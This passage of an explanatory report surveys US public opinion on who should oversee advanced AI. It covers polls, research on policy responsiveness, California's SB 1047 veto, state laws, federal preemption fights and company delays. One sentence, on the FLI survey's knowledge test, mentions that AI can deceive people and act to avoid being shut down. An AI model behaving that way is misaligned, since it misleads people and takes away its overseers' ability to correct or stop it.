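Other surveys have included options besides companies and governments, and respondents often preferred them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults run by the firm Bryson Gillette. The survey asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. The top three answers were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth. The order was similar for AI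 that matches human experts and for AI that far exceeds them.

Bryson Gillette also sorted people by how well they could identify what current AI can do. The 15% with the lowest scores put technology companies first, while the 24% with the highest scores favoured the two kinds of scientific organisation. Some of this link between knowledge and distrust of companies comes from the design of the test, which gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down. People who had heard about these dangers therefore scored higher.

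*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a RAND study presented at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025. It found near-agreement that oversight is important, but no such agreement on who should decide. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at six or higher, and 48% gave it a ten.

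The survey then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options, shown in random order, were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common single answer. More than half of those who chose another option picked one of the two partnerships, although large majorities of the sample also thought it important that the United States lead the world in AI.

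Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a sign that respondents had no opinion. It could equally mean that respondents had considered the list and trusted nobody on it, which would be stronger evidence of distrust, but the survey can't distinguish between the two.

The researchers also estimated that each extra point of importance someone gave to monitoring went with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". The odds were about 12% higher for the US government and 9% lower for private firms. Concern about Chinese leadership in AI went with higher odds of choosing the US government or private firms.

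The main weakness is the phrase "manage and operate" in the RAND survey. AIPI's majority wanted the government to set standards for systems that companies would continue to run. A person with that view had no obvious answer in the RAND survey, and might have chosen a public-private partnership, the US government or none of the above. Some of the apparent disagreement about who should oversee AI may therefore be about who should run it.

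Respondents to a YouGov (2026) poll were less sure about which government should act on AI than about whether AI needs more regulation. In the poll, 75% of adult citizens wanted more regulation of AI and 11% were not sure. Of the same people, 31% were in favour of the federal government blocking states from passing their own AI laws, 40% were opposed and 30% were not sure.

### A majority for government, split between governments

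In the Fox News poll of December 2025, the three government options (state governments, Congress and the president) together had 61%, against 28% for the tech industry. That is close to the 62% to 24% split in favor of government-led standards in AIPI's forced choice. The industry was the most popular single answer in the Fox News poll because support for government was divided among three options.

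A majority can therefore favor government while disagreeing deeply about which level of government. But adding up the three options assumes that people who chose one level would prefer another level to the industry, and the Fox News poll didn't test this. Someone may have chosen their state because they distrust the federal government more than the industry.

The size of the majority depends on the people who chose the states. Suppose the poll had offered only the federal government and the tech industry, and that nobody who chose the industry or no regulation would switch to the federal side. Congress and the president start with 35%. If everyone who chose the states switched to the federal government, it would have 61%. If they all switched to the industry, the industry would have at least 54%. A federal majority would need about 15 of the 26 points that went to the states, or nearly six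 in ten of those voters.

AIPI's result suggests that most people who chose the states would move to the federal government, because its question left out the states and 62% still chose the federal government. In Annenberg's poll, 52% preferred federal to state leadership, which also suggests that many people would accept federal leadership. But these polls differed in date, population and wording, so the match between 61% and 62% could be a coincidence. A pollster could settle this cheaply by asking each voter for a second choice.

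### "The public should decide"

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who lost a race for Congress in 2026, offered a different answer in September when he launched Who Decides, a non-profit meant to "give the American people a say in how AI develops". According to Gioino (2026), it had raised $10 million, and Bores wanted it to help build a shared AI agenda among advocacy groups that Democrats already trust.

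In a poll of 1,502 registered voters conducted for the new organisation, Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public should decide the future of AI development. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes the alternative as "billionaires in Silicon Valley". If voters saw the same contrast, the result is not surprising, because few people would side with billionaires against the public.

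A voter who agrees that the public should decide has ruled out little more than leaving the matter to a few executives. That voter could still favor a law passed by Congress, separate state laws, a referendum or a panel of randomly chosen citizens. Even an opponent of regulation could agree, on the grounds that consumers decide by choosing which products to buy. The public can't inspect a new model before its release, so someone has to act on its behalf, and the Fox News respondents split over who that should be.

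Bores thinks public opinion on AI is unsettled. He told Gioino that most voters have ready answers on subjects like Medicare, but that even the questions about AI are still open.

His organisation's poll also measured how much voters said they cared about AI compared with other issues, and AI came last of 13. In January 2026 it had ranked 29th of 39 in a survey of 8,559 people by Blue Rose Research. That survey also found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. The two rankings used different lists of issues, so they can't show whether AI moved up or down between January and September.

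Most voters can consider AI regulation urgent while very few make it their main concern. In the May Fox News poll, 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, but the question didn't include a comparison with the cost of living or health care.

The split in answers is also harder to interpret because the public pays little attention to the issue. Someone who has rarely thought about who should oversee AI may pick whichever body sounds most competent that day, and could change their mind after a few months of public debate. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would show how many have a settled preference, but the polls on who should decide each questioned people only once.

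## Whether public preferences have changed decisions

Opinions that people hold loosely can still affect what officials do, but a match between a policy and what the majority wants, called congruence, doesn't prove that they did. Public opinion influenced a decision only if the decision would have been different had opinion been different. A governor who signs a popular bill only because a donor asked him to has made a congruent decision that the public didn't influence. A legislature that passes a weak version of a popular bill to calm angry voters was influenced by them, even though it didn't give them what they wanted.

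### What political scientists have found

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared state law with estimates of each state's public opinion on 39 policies, in areas such as abortion, health care and law enforcement. Policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, roughly what chance would produce. Yet a state was more likely to have a policy if more of its people supported it, so opinion did seem to matter. Matches were also more common on issues that got more public attention. Individual legislators matched majority opinion somewhat more often, voting with it 66% of the time according to Matsusaka (2025).

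In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page checked whether the federal government adopted each of 1,779 policy changes within four years of pollsters asking about it between 1981 and 2002. Average citizens' support predicted adoption when considered alone. The link almost vanished once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of affluent people and the positions of interest groups, so they concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence. Even when 80% of the public supported a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time.

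Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, replied that these data can't separate the influence of the two income groups. The preferences of middle-income and affluent people correlated at 0.94, and the results depended heavily on an assumption about measurement error. When Enns modeled the public as one group, going from the least to the most popular proposal multiplied the odds of adoption by about 22, while going from the strongest business opposition to the strongest business support multiplied them by about 11. The difference between the two effects could be chance. These results are still correlational, and Enns accepts that the very rich may have influence that the data can't detect.

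A single AI decision that matches or contradicts public opinion is therefore weak evidence about the public's influence. Better evidence comes from the reasons decision-makers gave, the timing of their decisions, and what else could explain them.

### California's veto and the rival polls

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both had poll results to show Governor Gavin Newsom before he vetoed the bill in September 2024. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm.

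| Poll (2024) | What respondents read about the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July 9 | Safety tests and liability for catastrophes, then arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision, Aug. 9–12 | A new state agency, fines for small startups and companies leaving California | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball, Sept. 13–14 | Audits, a new state board and lawsuits, then arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

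The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted the second poll. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt 2024) gives the question's full wording. The pollsters told people that small startups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not following the orders of "state bureaucrats", and included no argument for the bill. Garrison Lovely pointed out in The American Prospect that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A Chamber representative told him that the question drew on the bill's language about penalties.

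The wording in the AI Policy Institute (AIPI)'s *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) was fairer but not neutral. AIPI told respondents that developers would be liable only if they "did not take appropriate precautions", which is hard to object to, but also included opponents' warnings about red tape and companies leaving. The question AIPI wrote with Ball included a different objection, that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry. A majority supported the bill when presented with either set of objections, so the Chamber's result probably reflects its one-sided description more than settled opposition.

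But AIPI's July survey also showed that support was soft. While 59% supported the bill, 52% wanted Newsom to sign it and 47% wanted their legislators to vote for it, with more than a third unsure about the legislators' vote. 38% said they would be more likely to vote for a legislator who supported the bill, 16% said less likely, and 47% said it would make no difference, so politicians could reasonably expect to survive a decision against the majority.

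The polls' differing results on whether California should act are compatible, because someone can prefer a federal law and still want a state law when there isn't one. In the Chamber's poll, 51% thought the federal government was best placed to make AI policy and 25% preferred the state. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it* reports that 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress didn't act, while 34% wanted only federal rules.

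Newsom (2024) did not mention public opinion in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He agreed that California needed safety rules but wanted them based on "empirical evidence and science".

Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, blamed the tech industry's influence. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, she called the veto evidence of "a dangerous disconnect between public interest and policy action". The industry had lobbied hard. The American Prospect reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator had hired lobbyists with ties to Newsom, and that eight Democratic members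 of Congress from California had asked him for a veto.

Newsom's defenders can answer that a governor should know more about a bill than a respondent who has just read a paragraph about it. Polls also can't establish whether computing power is a good measure of danger. Respect for expertise justified looking beyond the polls, but it didn't require a veto, because experts disagreed about SB 1047 too. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it.

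### The state laws that followed

A year later, Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Californians already favoured the stricter bill in 2024, so a swing in opinion probably doesn't explain why he changed course. The more obvious differences are that SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure, and that an expert group Newsom appointed after the veto had by then published its recommendations.

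In a June 2025 poll, 84% of respondents supported New York's RAISE Act, according to The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s*, though the SB 1047 polls are a reason to be cautious about such a high figure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December. It requires safety frameworks and the disclosure of serious incidents within 72 hours. Its sponsors had wanted fines of $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, but cut them to $1 million and $3 million to align with California's law.

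In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The audit requirement matches the strong support for independent testing in national polls, but those polls are weak evidence of what people in Illinois wanted.

All three states moved towards what the majority wanted, but the sponsors' compromises in New York show that a general preference for regulation is little guide to the details of a law. A poll in which 84% of respondents support a bill may not show whether they would accept fines a tenth as large.

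### One expensive race in New York

Alex Bores, who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that groups favouring AI safety rules, including one that Anthropic funds, spent $19 million to support him. Leading the Future, a group with ties to OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz, spent $8 million against him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

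Bores lost even though AI groups supporting him spent more than twice as much as those opposing him, so the race is poor evidence that money from opponents of regulation decides elections. Voters did not reject AI regulation either, since Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised after winning to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Some feared that the result would nevertheless scare other politicians away from regulating AI.

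Voters had many other reasons to choose between them. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) describes the contest as several referendums at once, including ones on experience, the rule of law and the appeal of the Kennedy name. AI also ranks low among voters' concerns nationally.

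The race shows that a large sum spent on behalf of an advocate of AI rules can fail to elect him. It can't show how Bores would have done without the spending on either side, or how a supporter of regulation would do against an opponent of it. The spending may also have been aimed at politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending partly sends "a signal to other politicians" about what they risk by regulating without the industry's input, or the support available to those who do regulate. If he is right, its main effect would be on bills that legislators decide not to write, and election results would not show it.

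### The fights over preemption

The strongest case that public opinion has influenced a federal decision on AI is the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Common Sense Media's poll had found that the ban was unpopular with voters of both parties.

Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, also attributed the result to what people wanted. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) quotes him as saying, "People want AI, but they want to be protected from abuse." But Murphy was speaking months later, and as an opponent of the ban he had a reason to present it as unpopular. Some Republicans were defending a principle that has little to do with AI. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene argued that states must keep the right to make laws "on AI and anything else". Public opposition probably made the vote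 easier, but senators could have voted the same way to protect the states' powers.

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025 but failed to get it into the annual defence bill. That December, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed federal rules and a three-year bar on some state laws, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the bar focused on laws about how companies develop AI models. It would have covered much of what California and New York had just enacted.

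By December, the politics had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three major federal proposals, including Trahan's own revised bill, none of which would override stronger state laws. It calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The shift fits the polls, including AIPI's finding that only 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI. But preemption was already unpopular in 2025, so its unpopularity can't by itself explain why legislators dropped it in late 2026. Public opinion seems mainly to have made each attempt at preemption politically difficult, until other events led legislators to drop it.

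### Congress without a law

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no binding law on advanced AI. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal have pressed leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A report on three Senate proposals found no timetable for a vote on any of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

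The three newer proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which is close to the required review that AIPI's respondents preferred. Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

This mismatch between public opinion and federal policy is common, though advocates see it as proof that Congress ignores a clear majority. Gilens and Page found that most policy changes with 80% support failed, and support for federal AI rules is usually lower than that. A bill can fail because leaders never schedule a vote, in which case nobody has to give a reason. The polls also offer little help in choosing between a licensing system and a milder law.

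Even legislators who want to act don't necessarily start with public opinion. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) opened with warnings from AI experts and industry executives and welcomed the companies' own calls for regulation.

### Trump, China and the pace of development

President Trump's refusal to slow AI development is the clearest case of a decision that went against the polls on AI's pace. In Fox News and Pew polls in January and February 2026, majorities said AI was moving too fast. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that Trump responded the next day by saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". He blamed the warnings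 on unnamed "negative forces".

Two weeks later, Trump compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he also opposed working with China on AI because the United States was "leading by a lot".

His argument has some merit, because a president has to consider what China would do, and most poll questions about the pace of AI development didn't mention China. Garekar adds in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) that Trump and his allies see the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving. A leading AI company could indeed benefit if everyone had to slow down.

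But the public doesn't rank the race with China as highly as Trump does. The Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Republicans cared more about competition than Democrats did, and in the CBS News/YouGov poll fewer than half of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. Trump may therefore have disagreed with most of the country but not with his own voters. If the danger of slowing down is that China won't, an agreement with China would be one way to reduce that danger, so his refusal to cooperate is harder to defend on those grounds.

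The administration still opposed majority opinion on slowing AI down, but it had moved closer to the majority on oversight. Trump had said that "we can put guardrails" on AI, and a White House body, the SI Force, had given developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing by December.

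*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the administration's change of attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced the cyberattack abilities of its Mythos model. Most Americans had wanted more regulation well before then, which suggests that something other than polls caused the change.

### When voters decided directly

On November 3, 2026, voters in parts of ten states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, which house the computers behind AI. Opponents of data centres won almost all of them, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, the news site Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

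Voters certainly had influence here, because their votes were the decisions. But they were deciding on construction in their own areas, and opponents mostly talked about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Someone could vote against a data centre and have no view on who should approve a new AI model. Measures like these also tend to reach the ballot where residents have already organised against a project, so the results don't represent the country. Even though Trump has continued to support data centres, the results do show that people can stop part of the industry's expansion when the law gives them a vote, but there is no similar vote on training or releasing a model.

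### What the companies chose

Companies still make those choices. OpenAI recently shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

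Public opinion was not among the reasons reported for either decision. Both were small steps in the direction that majorities favour. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

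Companies could still be responding to the public without admitting it, since they have customers to keep and regulators to satisfy. Company leaders may also influence public opinion, since the autumn polls that Hendrix collected followed Amodei's first call for a slowdown.
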